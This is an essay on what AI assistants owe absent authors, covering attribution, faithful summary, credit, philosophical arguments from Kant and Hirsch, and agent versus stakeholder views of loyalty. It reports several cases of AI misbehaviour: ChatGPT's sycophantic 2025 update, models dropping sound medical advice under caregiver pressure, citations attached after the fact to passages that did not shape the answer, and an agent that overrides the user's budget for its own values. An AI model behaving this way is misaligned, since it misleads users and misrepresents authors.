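# What an AI assistant owes to the absent authors whose work it represents

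## How an assistant comes to speak for people who are not there

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. People often ask it to explain or summarize what somebody else wrote. A student might ask for a book's argument, a manager for a summary of a consultant's report, and a voter for an economist's views on rents. The assistant answers in its own words. The original author never sees the answer, so she cannot object if it misstates her view.

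An *absent author* is a person or organisation who is not present when an assistant represents their work, and the *source text* is that work. Reporters, reviewers and teachers have always spoken for absent authors, but they do it under their own names and to readers who can complain, while an assistant does it in conversations that only the user reads.

### The user, the developer and the absent author

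Three parties have a stake in an assistant's answer. The user requests it. The developer trains the model or builds a product around it, and can give it standing instructions (a *system prompt*) before the user's first message. The absent author supplied the material. Only the user and the developer can tell the assistant what to do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) names OpenAI, developers and users as the sources of instruction in its "chain of command".

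Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, call this arrangement the "single-user assumption". They use *principal* for a user whose goals and instructions the assistant should act on, and *non-user* for someone who is affected by the assistant's work but does not operate it. An absent author is a non-user who enters the conversation purely as information. Research on assistants has paid such people little attention. Chen and colleagues counted 123 appearances of additional people across 58 studies, and in only 8 did the person enter purely as information. Their examples are friends and colleagues whose messages are in a user's mailbox. Their search terms included "bystander" and "third-party" but nothing for writers or sources, so they will have missed work on citation, and the count mostly reflects how one field frames the problem.

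*User alignment* means training and instructing an assistant to pursue what its user wants or would benefit from. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, something scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Whoever supplies the scores shapes the behaviour. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to about 40 hired contractors who wrote and compared sample responses, the researchers who instructed those contractors, and the customers whose requests formed the training data. They also listed "the broader population who may be directly or indirectly affected" among the stakeholders, but did not measure what that population thought.

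Developers have since added more signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scored responses on whether they were correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec (its public document on how its models should behave), and on whether users liked them. Before a release, it also let a small group of users try the new model and looked at their ratings and how they used it. OpenAI published this after an April 2025 update made ChatGPT markedly *sycophantic* (too eager to agree and please). It suspected several causes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

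No signal on that list comes from the people whose work the assistant reports. The check on correctness gives authors some protection, since a false account of an essay is a false answer. But a checker without the essay will miss a misquotation, and an account can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

The nearest evidence on how models treat an absent party comes from medicine. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which caregivers sought advice on the care of a child, a pet or an elderly parent. When the caregiver pressed for a clinically worse option, models that had first given sound advice abandoned it more often than in neutral conversations, by 10 to 51 percentage points depending on the model. In a set of eldercare cases, the effect was about the same whether the patient or the caregiver voiced the preference.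 The models asked about the patient's own wishes, or recommended checking them, in only 12.6% of their first inappropriate responses to caregivers in that set. Instructing models to put the patient first helped somewhat. In the children's cases, it reduced the rate at which one model abandoned sound advice from 40.1% to 32.4%.

This is only an analogy. A patient could lose her health, and there is clinical guidance on what she should get, whereas an author could lose reputation or readers and has no agreed standard to rely on. Still, the analogy suggests that an absent person's interests will count for little against those of the person typing unless someone designs the assistant to consider them.

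### Retrieval and parametric memory

An author's work can reach an answer by two routes. One is *retrieval*, in which the system fetches documents from the web or a database while answering, so the model has the source text before it. *The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) treats a document that the user pastes in as a separate case, because the user then bears more of the blame for a missing citation. For the author the two cases are much the same, because in both the model has her exact words, name and caveats, provided they are in the text it receives. Many systems fetch only passages of a work, so a caveat in the last paragraph may never reach the model.

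*Parametric memory* is what a model retains from training. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until they predict text well, and it usually leaves no record of what the model learned from each text. Earp and colleagues imagine a scholar who drafts a paragraph with ChatGPT. The paragraph closely follows a forgotten paper in the training data, "Smith (1975)", but the scholar has never heard of Smith, and the model may be unable to trace the paragraph back to her. Nobody can be sure that it came from her, either, because a model might have arrived at the same idea even if Smith had never written anything.

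Models also memorise text very unevenly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models with freely downloadable parameters on 200 books. They gave each model a short passage from a book and computed how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so completely that it could produce nearly the whole text from the book's first few words.

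Language models often fail to name the people they quote or discuss. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed 11 models quotations and asked who wrote them. The strongest models were right only 21 to 27% of the time. When the researchers asked for a quotation's context instead of its author, GPT-5.1 named nobody in roughly half to two thirds of cases, and it omitted white male authors least often. Supplying the author's name in retrieved text helped a great deal, but GPT-5.1 still failed to give the right name in about 4 to 12% of cases, depending on the group of authors, and one weaker model failed in up to 32%. The prompt allowed only a one-sentence answer, and Berman and colleagues do not claim that naming the author is always the correct choice.

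An answer can also mix the two routes, and a reader cannot tell them apart. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact in the retrieved passages, typically a date, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original fact, it had answered from memory rather than from the passages. In six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test this way came from memory. The figure depended partly on how far the false date was from the true one. In the four larger models, 89 to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

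In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) describe how a model writes its answer first and then attaches whichever passage looks close enough. On questions based on Wikipedia, they found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful in this sense, and training that rewarded correct answers did not lower the rate. A citation may therefore credit someone whose text played no part in the answer, while the writer who did shape it goes unnamed.

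Asking the assistant where its answer came from is only a partial remedy. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found that a model's reply to that question depends on internal traces left from answering. When they copied those traces from one run to another, the reply changed to match, although the document and the answer stayed the same. So the reply has some connection with the earlier computation, but they did not establish that such replies are generally accurate. Tracing sources from outside the model also has limits. *DataDignity* (2026) presents a method that ranks candidate source documents for a given output, but warns that a high rank does not prove that the document caused the output.

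### From quotation to borrowed voice

What an assistant does with a source text varies, and each form carries its own risk for the author.

*Verbatim quotation* gives the author's exact words and marks them as hers. Anyone with the text can check it, though an accurate quotation can still mislead if it omits a qualification in the next sentence. A *paraphrase* restates a passage in other words, so checking it requires comparing meanings. A *summary* shortens the work, so someone other than the author decides what mattered. A *synthesis* of many sources blurs their individual positions, and a phrase such as "experts agree" may describe a view that none of the experts holds in that form.

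An assistant goes furthest in speaking for an author when it writes in the author's *voice*, because the words are new and there is no source text to check them against. In August 2025, the writing tool Grammarly launched a feature called "Expert Review". The Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* describes how it offered AI-generated suggestions that purported to come from well-known writers, including Stephen King and the late Carl Sagan. The company appears to have asked none of them for permission and has since withdrawn the tool, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*. Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026) reported that the journalist Julia Angwin, one of the people named, filed a proposed class action in March 2026. The complaint concerns the use of people's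 names on advice they never gave, which is *false attribution*, or assigning to an author words or claims that are not hers.

### Three candidate duties

An assistant might owe an absent author three things. *Faithful representation* is an account that preserves the source's claims, its main qualifications and the author's level of confidence. Its opposite, *distortion*, would give a reasonable reader a wrong view of what the author said, whether through error, omission or changed emphasis. *Credit* means naming the author or source so that a reader can recognise and find it. *Restraint about substitution* means holding back from answers that remove the user's need to consult the source. For example, an assistant might give the main point and a link, and leave the rest to the original.

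Earp and colleagues argue that a language model is not a moral agent and cannot carry blame. "What an assistant owes" is therefore shorthand for how its developers ought to make it behave.

An assistant can fulfil one of these duties while breaking another. If it garbles a newspaper's findings but names and links the newspaper, the credit harms the newspaper by attaching its name to the error. An assistant might also set out Smith's argument accurately without naming her. Earp and colleagues point out that a scholar who discloses the use of AI no longer takes credit for Smith's idea, but Smith still receives none. Without her name, readers also cannot find the later papers that corrected her mistakes.

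An accurate, properly credited summary can still lose the author readers. The assistant's duties to the author conflict here, because a fuller and more faithful summary gives people less reason to open the original.

### Rivera's five towns

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Rivera, an essayist, looks at five towns that adopted a new housing rule. Rents fell in two of them afterwards and stayed flat in three, and she warns against generalising from this. A user who is writing to the local council in favour of the rule asks an assistant what support the essay offers. The assistant could reply in any of these ways:

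| Version | The assistant's reply |
|---|---|
| Faithful | After the rule, rents fell in two of Rivera's five towns and stayed flat in three. She warns against generalising from this. |
| Selective | Rivera looked at towns that adopted the rule. In two of them, rents fell afterwards. |
| Overgeneralised | Rivera's essay shows that the rule brings rents down. |
| Invented quotation | As Rivera writes, "the rule has finally given tenants some relief." |

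The invented quotation is false attribution, even if Rivera would agree with the sentiment. *Overgeneralisation* means restating a limited finding as a broader one than the author claimed. It is almost as easy to identify, because the reply turns a finding about two towns into a general law about the rule, which Rivera warned against. All four replies name her, so they do not differ in whether they give credit.

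The selective version is harder to judge because both of its sentences are true. They would be a fair answer if the user had asked where rents fell. As a summary of the essay's findings on the rule, they are misleading, because a reasonable reader would never guess that most of the towns saw no change. The user did ask for support, and an assistant can give it honestly by offering the two towns as the best evidence in the essay and mentioning the other three along with Rivera's warning. That reply also serves the user better, because a councillor who has read the essay will bring up the flat rents at once. So far, a duty to the user is enough to explain why the assistant should be faithful, without any duty to Rivera.

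Suppose instead that the user has read the whole essay, knows about the three flat towns, and still wants the selective version. The assistant is then no longer misleading the user. If its reply is still wrong, it wrongs either the councillors who will read the letter or Rivera, whose name is now used to support a conclusion she declined to draw. If the user only wants the sentences for private notes, no councillors will read them, and only Rivera could have a complaint. Does the assistant still owe her anything, or did it only ever owe these duties to a user who wants the truth?

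## Philosophical arguments for and against duties to authors

If only the user will read the notes, whether the assistant owes Rivera anything depends on where a duty to her could come from. Philosophers and critics have tried to base such a duty on an author's right to speak for herself, respect for persons, and fairness to people as sources of knowledge. Most of them wrote long before AI assistants existed, so their arguments need some adapting. Such arguments can show what follows from a principle, and test cases can show where the principle gives odd results, but finding out how often assistants mistreat authors requires experiments and audits.

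### Kant on speaking in another's name

Printers in eighteenth-century Germany often reissued books without permission, including those of the philosopher Immanuel Kant. In 1785, Kant, in *Of the Injustice of Counterfeiting Books*, tried to show that this was wrong without treating an author's ideas as property. He compared a book to a speech. The author addresses the public, and the publisher delivers the speech on the author's behalf, much as an agent does business for a client. His argument runs as follows:

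- Anyone who conducts another person's business in that person's name, against that person's will, must hand over the profits and make good any loss.
- To publish a book is to conduct the author's business in the author's name.
- An unauthorised reprinter does this against the author's will.
- So the reprinter must hand over the profits and make good the loss.

The historian Friedemann Kawohl, in *Commentary on Kant's essay "On the Injustice of Reprinting Books" (1785)*, calls the offence of unauthorised reprinting "agency without authority". Kant's argument depends largely on the claim that a book is an act and not just a thing. He thought anyone who owned a drawing could copy it and sell the copies without mentioning the artist, because the owner can do that in his own name. He thought writing was different because whoever publishes it is delivering someone else's speech and has to present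 it as that person's. On this account, the reprinter injures the authorised publisher rather than the author, because the author has already handed the business over to the publisher.

Kant held that someone who shortens, expands or revises a book until it is substantially new does the author no wrong by publishing it in his own name, though it would be wrong to publish it under the original author's name. He also saw no wrong to the author in translations, which he considered a different speech even when the thoughts are exactly the same.

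On Kant's view, an assistant that writes "here is my summary of Rivera's essay" needs no permission, because it resembles a person who publishes an abridgement in his own name. A reply that begins "Rivera says" is normally a report about her, not speech in her name. The assistant vouches that she said it, while Rivera remains responsible for the claim itself. If such reports needed permission, newspapers could not cover a speech without the speaker's consent. Kant's argument therefore permits both phrasings. It rules out invented quotations and essays in Rivera's voice that pass for her own, because both put new work under her name.

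The overgeneralised reply, "Rivera's essay shows that the rule brings rents down", is harder to classify because the assistant uses its own words but relies on Rivera's authority. Kant did not discuss this sort of misreporting, but he did say that an authorised publisher can require the author to acknowledge the published speech and answer for it. Nobody could require Rivera to do that for a conclusion she warned against, which suggests that the reply also uses her name without authorisation.

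Kant's phrase "in his own name" is hard to apply to AI assistants. A person who abridges a book can answer for the result. A language model cannot take blame, as Earp and colleagues argue, so nobody is responsible for what it calls "my summary" unless the developer or the user accepts that responsibility.

Kant's argument also gives authors little protection against works that readers use as substitutes for theirs. One of his reasons for ruling out a second publisher was that two publishers serving the same public would ruin each other, and a summary can take readers away from an essay. But he treated an abridgement as a separate undertaking and gave the first author no claim against it.

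Jurists mostly rejected the theory. According to Kawohl, the next generation of German writers wanted to earn a living from writing and preferred a property right they could sell. In 1907 the jurist Josef Kohler called the idea of an author speaking through every copy the product of "a wholly unjuristic mind". That is a serious objection to a theory of copyright, but it matters less here, because the wrong to explain is attributing to someone words they did not say, and a theory about speech is better suited to that than a theory about property.

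### Hirsch on respecting what an author meant

Kant's argument is about who may speak in an author's name. In *The Aims of Interpretation*, the American literary scholar E. D. Hirsch asked what readers owe to an author's meaning. He separated a text's *meaning* from its *significance*, which is the relation between that meaning and something else, such as a reader's own concerns. He conceded that the same words can support several readings, so nothing in a text requires readers to look for what its author meant. He considered the choice of what to look for an ethical one, and thought readers should try to recover the author's meaning.

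García Landa (1991), in *Authorial Intention in Literary Hermeneutics*, quotes the maxim in which Hirsch summed this up. Those who "interpret as a vocation" should not disregard an author's intention unless there is "a powerful overriding value" in doing so. Leschert (1992), in *A Change of Meaning, Not a Change of Mind*, sets out the reasoning behind it:

- A person's speech is an extension of the person.
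- To use her words for one's own purposes, without respect for what she meant, is therefore like using her as a means to one's own ends.
- Everyone feels indignant when others distort their meaning.
- So everyone has an obligation not to distort the meaning of others.

The inference from indignation to obligation is weak, because authors also resent accurate criticism, and nobody has a duty to spare them that. Indignation is evidence of a duty only when it is justified, so the argument depends mostly on the comparison with using a person. That comparison needs limits too, since people quote each other for their own purposes all the time, and Rivera presumably published her essay so that others could use it. Her real complaint is against someone who uses her standing to support a conclusion she declined to draw.

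The distinction between meaning and significance helps explain the mistake. Rivera meant, among other things, that rents fell in two of the five towns. The user is free to conclude that two towns are reason enough for the council to try the rule, but this is a view about her essay's significance. An assistant can help the user argue for that conclusion, as long as it does not present it as Rivera's.

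Hirsch addressed his maxim to people who interpret for a living. Someone who misreads a novel on a train has hardly failed in a duty. An assistant is closer to a professional interpreter than to a casual reader, because it interprets texts for large numbers of people who may never read them. The maxim also has exceptions. Leschert lists some that Hirsch discussed, including medieval Christians who read pagan literature as allegory, editors who see how to improve a text, and adults speaking to young children. Explaining a text to a child is an ordinary request for an assistant. The child's need to understand can justify leaving out Rivera's qualifications, but it would hardly justify reversing her findings.

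Hirsch thought a reader could find the author's meaning but could never be certain of having found it. A duty based on his view therefore requires only a reasonable effort, and an assistant that is unsure what a passage means can partly fulfil it by telling the user so.

### Whether meaning belongs to the author

Other critics deny that the author has any special claim over what a text means. In 1946 the American critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a literary work. The French critic Roland Barthes later announced "the death of the author" and, in a line García Landa quotes, wrote that a text's unity lies "not in its origin, but in its destination", meaning the reader. These views suggest an argument against any duty of faithful representation. If language and readers make the meaning, the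 author does not own it, and a reader who finds a different meaning takes nothing from her.

Even if the argument holds for poems, it does not apply to most of what people ask assistants to summarise. Wimsatt and Beardsley themselves set apart "practical messages", which succeed only if the reader correctly infers the intention. Rivera's essay and a consultant's report are both practical messages in this sense. "Rivera concluded that the rule lowers rents" is also a statement about a person, and it would be false even if her essay had many legitimate readings. Barthes's view gives a user some freedom to read a poem in a new way, but it does not justify an assistant in attributing that reading to the poet.

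Hirsch had a blunter reply. A theorist who denied that correct interpretation was possible once told Hirsch that he had misinterpreted the theorist's writings.

Critics of intention are right that the author does not have the final say on what her text means. If Rivera meant to warn against generalising but forgot to include the warning, a summary without it is still faithful. García Landa defends the author's intention as a guide to interpretation, but he does not accept every meaning an author later claims. A faithful summary should therefore convey what a competent reader would take the author to have meant, given the text and its context.

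### Charity and uncommon testimony

Competent readers can still disagree, and the *principle of charity* is a common way to choose between their readings. The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle in 1959, and W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson made it famous. Davidson argued that nobody can understand a speaker at all without assuming that most of her beliefs are true. In everyday argument, the principle is more modest. It means preferring the most reasonable reading when a passage allows several.

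The case for applying the principle of charity to absent authors is that they cannot say which reading they intended. An uncharitable guess may make Rivera look foolish to someone who will never check her essay. Charity usually helps the user too, since a user who knows only the weakest version of an argument will be unprepared for the strong one. But the principle only helps to choose among readings that the text allows. If Rivera contradicts herself on pages 4 and 9, a summary that silently repairs the contradiction misrepresents her essay.

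Charity also tends to move an unusual author's views towards ordinary opinion, because the interpreter decides what counts as reasonable. This is a particular danger for people whose experience is rare. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *testimonial injustice* for cases in which a hearer, out of prejudice, gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves. This wrongs the speaker as a knower, in addition to any other harm it does her.

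In 2026 Sylwia Frankowska-Takhari, an accessibility specialist at the publisher Springer Nature, drew on Fricker's idea in a post about AI summaries. She pasted excerpts from two published studies of disabled academics into Microsoft Copilot and asked for the key themes. One participant had described being "kicked out" of a doctoral programme after a diagnosis of schizophrenia, which Copilot summarised as "identity disruption and emotional strain". Another had expected a support system but found "you're on your own". Copilot turned this into "administrative barriers and the burden of self-advocacy". A complaint that academia assumes everyone can work a 60-hour week became "cultural norms of overwork and inflexibility".

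Frankowska-Takhari found no factual errors in the summary and called the change "moral compression", in which the themes survive but the anger and the criticism of institutions fade. The doctoral example seems worse, because the participant said that a university had done something to her and the summary leaves out the university. The summary handles the sentence about the 60-hour week much better. Hirsch counted feeling, mood and value as part of what a text means, so on his account even a change of tone can lose meaning.

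She also argued that systems built to find patterns will favour recurring experiences and treat rare ones as peripheral, although a rare account may reveal the most serious harm. Her examples show softened language, not the loss of rare accounts, and they come from one informal exercise with no human summary for comparison. Asking for themes across several people also encourages abstraction. The exercise is a good reason to measure the effect, but it doesn't show how common the effect is.

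It is also not clear that the result is testimonial injustice. Fricker's definition requires prejudice, and Frankowska-Takhari accepts that AI tools are not moral agents capable of it. A system could still reproduce a prejudice from its training data, but to show this, a researcher would have to find that it softens or discounts the same testimony more when it comes from one group than from another. Berman and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 omitted white male authors least often, which is roughly this type of evidence, though it concerns names rather than credibility. Without such evidence, the altered account of the doctoral student can be faulted for distorting what she said, but not for prejudice against her.

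### What credit is for

An assistant can respect an author's meaning perfectly and still leave out her name. Whether that wrongs her depends on what credit does.

One function of credit is to reward scholars. Earp and colleagues point out that a scholar's reputation affects hiring, promotion and funding, so work that uses her idea without naming her can hurt her chances of all three. This argument is strong when the user publishes the result. It is weaker when the user only wants to learn about her idea, because leaving her name out of one private answer does her very little harm. The harm becomes serious only if millions of answers leave out the same people.

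Crediting Smith also lets a reader trace the claim to her evidence and judge it. That mainly benefits the reader, so an assistant would have reason to name her even if she did not care about recognition.

A name also shows who has to answer for a claim. Goh (2025) argues in *A Biography of I. Kant* that Kant used his printed name to hold himself and others accountable for what they contributed to public debate. But accountability can be dangerous. Goh discusses the literary scholar Robert Griffin's work on the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when many English books appeared without the author's name, which could protect writers from social and political trouble. An assistant that worked out who was behind a pseudonym and announced it would be giving credit that the author had declined. Crediting her properly means using the name she chose to publish under.

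Duties to authors do not require an assistant to name a source for every idea. In 1793 the philosopher J. G. Fichte argued that a book involves three kinds of property (Kawohl, *Commentary on Fichte*). The buyer owns the physical copy, the author and her readers share the ideas once they are published, and the author alone owns the form in which she expressed them. On this view, an assistant may freely pass on Rivera's ideas. But shared ownership does not settle whether the assistant should say where they came from. Mathematicians, for example, still name the person who proved a theorem, even though anybody may use it.

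Martin (2026), in *Automated plagiarism*, gives a more practical test, based on what the audience knows and expects. A biologist need not cite Darwin for evolution, since every reader knows whose idea it was, and nobody expects children to credit the inventors of counting. A specific, recent finding would need a citation. Martin also warns against idealising human practice. He cites studies by MacRoberts and MacRoberts, which found that scientific papers cite only a small fraction of what influenced them, and points to politicians who take credit for their speechwriters' work without objection.

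He imagines dividing intellectual life into a domain where credit matters, such as scientific papers, and one where it does not. He puts Google's AI summaries in the second because readers are not expected to care about their sources. The stakes of a question are a better guide to whether credit matters than the type of product. His classification is plausible when someone asks how to boil an egg, but a user asking about a drug's side effects or a disputed news report has good reason to care about the source, whatever the product has led people to expect.

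Martin's larger proposal is to support writers in other ways, perhaps through a guaranteed income for everyone, and to put their work straight into the public domain. The argument from reward and the argument for restraint about substitution would then both lose much of their force, though people would still need names to trace claims.

### Ideas with no traceable origin

All of this assumes that somebody can find out whose idea it was. Parametric memory often makes that impossible. Earp and colleagues' case of the scholar and the forgotten "Smith (1975)" contains this argument:

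- An author deserves credit when her distinctive idea helps to shape someone else's work.
- Smith's idea, absorbed in training, helped to shape the scholar's paragraph.
- So Smith deserves credit, even though the scholar has never heard of her.

When a model passes on Smith's insight without naming her and a scholar unknowingly uses it, Earp and colleagues describe the result as something like a "perpetratorless crime". It resembles *cryptomnesia*, in which someone remembers an idea but forgets its source and believes it is their own. Earp and colleagues compare the model to a senior colleague who read Smith decades ago and now offers her insight as advice, with no memory of where it came from. The scholar can put some of the blame on that colleague. When a model takes the colleague's place, no one bears that share of the blame, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias calls a "responsibility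 gap". A popular model could also mislead far more people at once than one forgetful colleague.

The weak point is the claim that Smith's paper had any influence. Earp and colleagues arrange works on a spectrum. The Bible appears so often in training data that its influence is close to certain. "Jones (2005)", a paper well known in a small field, probably made a real contribution to an answer that contains its central idea. Smith's obscure paper may have made none. But Martin argues that the better known a work is, the less it needs a citation, so Smith has the most to gain from a mention even though the evidence for her influence is the weakest. Authors like Jones will have the strongest complaints, because their work probably contributed to the answer and is not common knowledge.

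A critic might add that nobody can have a duty to name a source that nobody can identify. The user may be unable to identify it while writing, but could still look for it afterwards. Earp and colleagues suggest that scholars treat AI text as a draft and search the literature for work that resembles it, and they ask whether developers should improve attribution. The search does not need to prove that Smith's paper caused the paragraph. Scholars cite earlier work because it came first as well as because they learned from it, so a researcher who reaches an idea independently and then discovers Smith should still cite her. An assistant with retrieval could run the same search for any distinctive claim and report what it finds as earlier work, without implying that the answer came from there.

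### Whether truthfulness to the user is enough

A sceptic can accept much of this and still deny that the assistant owes authors anything. The reasoning goes:

- Whenever an assistant wrongly misrepresents an author, it misleads the user.
- The duty not to mislead the user fully explains what is wrong.
- There is no reason to assume a further duty when an existing one explains the case.
- So the assistant owes the user the truth and owes the author nothing.

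The view that duties to authors reduce to honesty towards the user is attractive because it is simple. Honesty towards the user already rules out invented quotations and overgeneralised summaries. It also often gives the assistant a reason to credit authors, since the user needs names to check claims. A developer who accepts the view has only one duty to build into an assistant and never has to guess what an absent author would want. To test the view, we can look for cases in which the assistant deceives no user but still seems to do something wrong.

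A duty to the author isn't needed to explain what is wrong with a distortion the user ordered, such as the letter to the council that leaves out the three towns with flat rents. The letter deceives the councillors, though not the user, so the sceptic can object to it by extending truthfulness to everyone who is likely to read it. If the letter is openly a distortion, perhaps a satire on what Rivera ought to have concluded, the objection mostly disappears. An essay on Hirsch in Public Discourse makes a similar allowance for a critic who presents Regan and Goneril as the misunderstood heroines of *King Lear*. That reading would be nonsense as an account of Shakespeare's meaning, but a critic who openly inverted the play would be doing something different.

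The *private* distortion gives little support to a separate duty to authors. It might seem to require one, because nobody but the user will ever see it, and on the argument Leschert attributes to Hirsch, the user still treats Rivera as a means. Yet it is hard to say what Rivera has lost if the user fully understands that the notes are one-sided. The case may be uncomfortable because the user could find the notes a year later, forget how they came about, and tell someone that Rivera's towns all did well. A label such as "supporting evidence only" would prevent this, for the sake of the user and later readers.

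A flattering distortion is harder for the sceptic to explain. Suppose the assistant says that Rivera compared her five towns with five similar ones that had no rule. She made no such comparison, and adding it makes her essay look much stronger. If the user asked for an improved version of the argument and knows that the comparison is invented, the reply is unobjectionable. If the user believes the comparison is real, truthfulness explains why the reply is wrong, but not why Rivera would have a complaint. Her reputation has improved, so she has not obviously been harmed. She could still insist on a correction, because people will ask her for data she does not have and praise her for work she did not do.

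People can usually release others from duties owed to them. Suppose the members of an online forum agree that they do not mind an assistant mixing false quotations with real ones, so long as the posts are entertaining. They cannot tell which quotations are false, and they go on believing most of them. The members have given up their own claim to the truth, but if the assistant attributes an invented quotation to Rivera, she can still object because she never agreed to this. A duty owed only to readers cannot explain why she can object.

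The sceptic can reply that Rivera's complaint has nothing to do with authorship, since a plumber could object just as strongly to invented quotations. This is largely right, but in saying so the sceptic gives up the original conclusion and concedes that the assistant owes something to a person outside the conversation. The reply also suggests that faithful representation is mostly an ordinary duty not to spread falsehoods about people. Authors face the problem more often than plumbers because they have publicly made claims under their own names.

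Of an assistant's duties to authors, giving credit is the one that truthfulness explains least well. If an assistant explains Smith's idea accurately, without claiming it as its own, to a user who doesn't care where it came from, it misleads nobody. If Smith still deserves a mention, the reason must be fairness to her, and in a private conversation that reason is rather weak. Whether it should outweigh the user's wishes is a separate question.

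### Authors who have died

Epicurus's argument about death implies that a dead author cannot be wronged. On this view, harm requires someone who exists to suffer it, and a dead person no longer exists. Kant took a similar view of publishing, holding that a publisher's obligations to an author end when the author dies.

George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg argued in 1984 that people can be harmed after they die, because a living person has interests that extend beyond her own life, such as her reputation or the success of a cause. If someone ruins her reputation after her death, the person harmed is the living woman who cared about it. This seems to let the present change the past. Pitcher replied that later events can make something true of an earlier time without causing anything to happen then. If the world ended during the next president's term, it would already be true that the current president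 is the second to last. Others, such as James Stacey Taylor, remain unconvinced, and anyone who thinks that only a person's experiences can make her life go badly will reject Pitcher's account.

Even if Pitcher and Feinberg are right that the dead can be harmed, the consequences for an assistant are limited. A user who asks for a private conversation with an imitation of a long-dead essayist, knowing it is invented, does not affect the essayist's reputation or cause. Publishing the imitation as her real opinion could damage both. Grammarly publicly used Carl Sagan's name on writing advice, and Sagan, who was dead, could neither agree nor refuse.

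A developer who agrees with Epicurus that the dead cannot be harmed still has reason to represent their work carefully. Kant held that a publisher's obligation to the public survives the author, so the public could force the publisher to correct a mutilated or falsified edition. Readers need that protection more after the author dies. Rivera can write to the council to correct a misleading letter about her essay, but if she were dead, the councillors would have to find the mistake themselves. Crediting Smith can't help her get promoted if she has died, but readers still need her name to find the paper she wrote in 1975.

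## Loyalty to the user and its limits

A user may not want Smith's name in an answer or Rivera's warning in a letter to the council. An assistant that includes them anyway does its user a small disservice for someone else's sake. Someone who works for one person can still have duties to others, as a taxi driver goes where the passenger asks but has to stop for pedestrians. Writers on AI assistants disagree about how far these duties extend, and about whether outsiders' interests should shape an assistant's aims or only restrict its methods.

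### The assistant as the user's agent

On the *agent view*, an assistant works for its user alone, and only honesty and the law limit what it will do. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser with a built-in assistant, expressed this view during a dispute with Amazon, saying that users want assistants that work "on their behalf and no one else's" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

*Web User Agents* (2026), a draft from the architecture group of W3C, the web's main standards body, has a more careful version. W3C itself has not endorsed it. The draft covers *user agents*, which are software such as browsers that deals with websites on a person's behalf, and includes AI systems that summarise web pages. Under the draft, such software should put its user's interests above those of its maker and "any other party". It should also be honest with the user, which means working to present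 the truth as well as avoiding lies. Rivera would get an accurate summary under this rule, but only because the user needs one.

An older principle of web design also ranks users first. *The Priority of Constituencies Needs a Rewrite* (Notarte, 2023) quotes the principle that designers should consider "users over authors over implementors", where authors are the people who make web pages. Users' interests get more weight, but authors' interests still count. An author's interest can therefore decide the matter when the user has little at stake, as with adding Smith's name to an answer. Perplexity's "no one else's" excludes authors' interests even in such cases.

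The agent view also draws on the law of agency, under which a person who acts for someone else, the principal, owes them a duty of loyalty. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that this duty guards against agents exploiting their position. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) concludes that developers should train AI agents to be loyal to the principal except where that would break the law. In one example, a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $500. Two sellers offer identical products, and the agent picks the more expensive one because its seller has stated a commitment to ending animal cruelty. The agent has put its trained values ahead of the user's money. An assistant that toned down a review of Rivera's essay to spare her feelings, without telling the user, would be disloyal in the same way.

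Yet these arguments are mostly about developers and platforms that profit at the user's expense, for instance by instructing a shopping agent to favour certain sellers. They are a good reason to stop an assistant from secretly working for a company, but they don't show that people outside the conversation have no claims on it.

Loyalty does not require obedience, either. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that conversational agents should act as *fiduciaries*, people with a legal duty to serve another's interests, and should refuse some requests, such as one for advice on self-harm. But that refusal protects the user, and it would not protect Rivera if misquoting her helped the user.

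### The author as a stakeholder

On the *stakeholder view*, what an assistant should do depends partly on the interests of everyone its answer affects. Gabriel and Keeling, in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), argue that alignment involves four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society, which includes people who never use the assistant. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, whether by favouring the user over society or by unduly limiting the user's freedom for the sake of a collective goal. Gabriel and Keeling want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal". Authors have no separate place in this scheme, so Rivera would count as a member of society whom the user's request affects.

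It is hard to say what counts as disproportionate. Gabriel and Keeling accept some partiality towards the user, because the idea of an assistant seems to include it. They also doubt that anyone can simply weigh one person's benefit against another's harm, and suggest that rights should settle some conflicts instead. For other conflicts, they look to principles that people with different outlooks could endorse after a fair process, such as public deliberation. This is a sensible way to choose rules for millions of users, but it doesn't yet give a developer a way to decide how many readers Rivera would have to lose to outweigh saving each user ten minutes.

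Other recent work looks beyond the user. The abstract of a 2025 paper listed on Geoff Keeling's PhilPeople page calls alignment with human intentions an incomplete guide for AI systems, and the paper's subtitle proposes "the fair treatment of claims". *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) calls for agents that respect societal norms as well as the intentions of users and developers.

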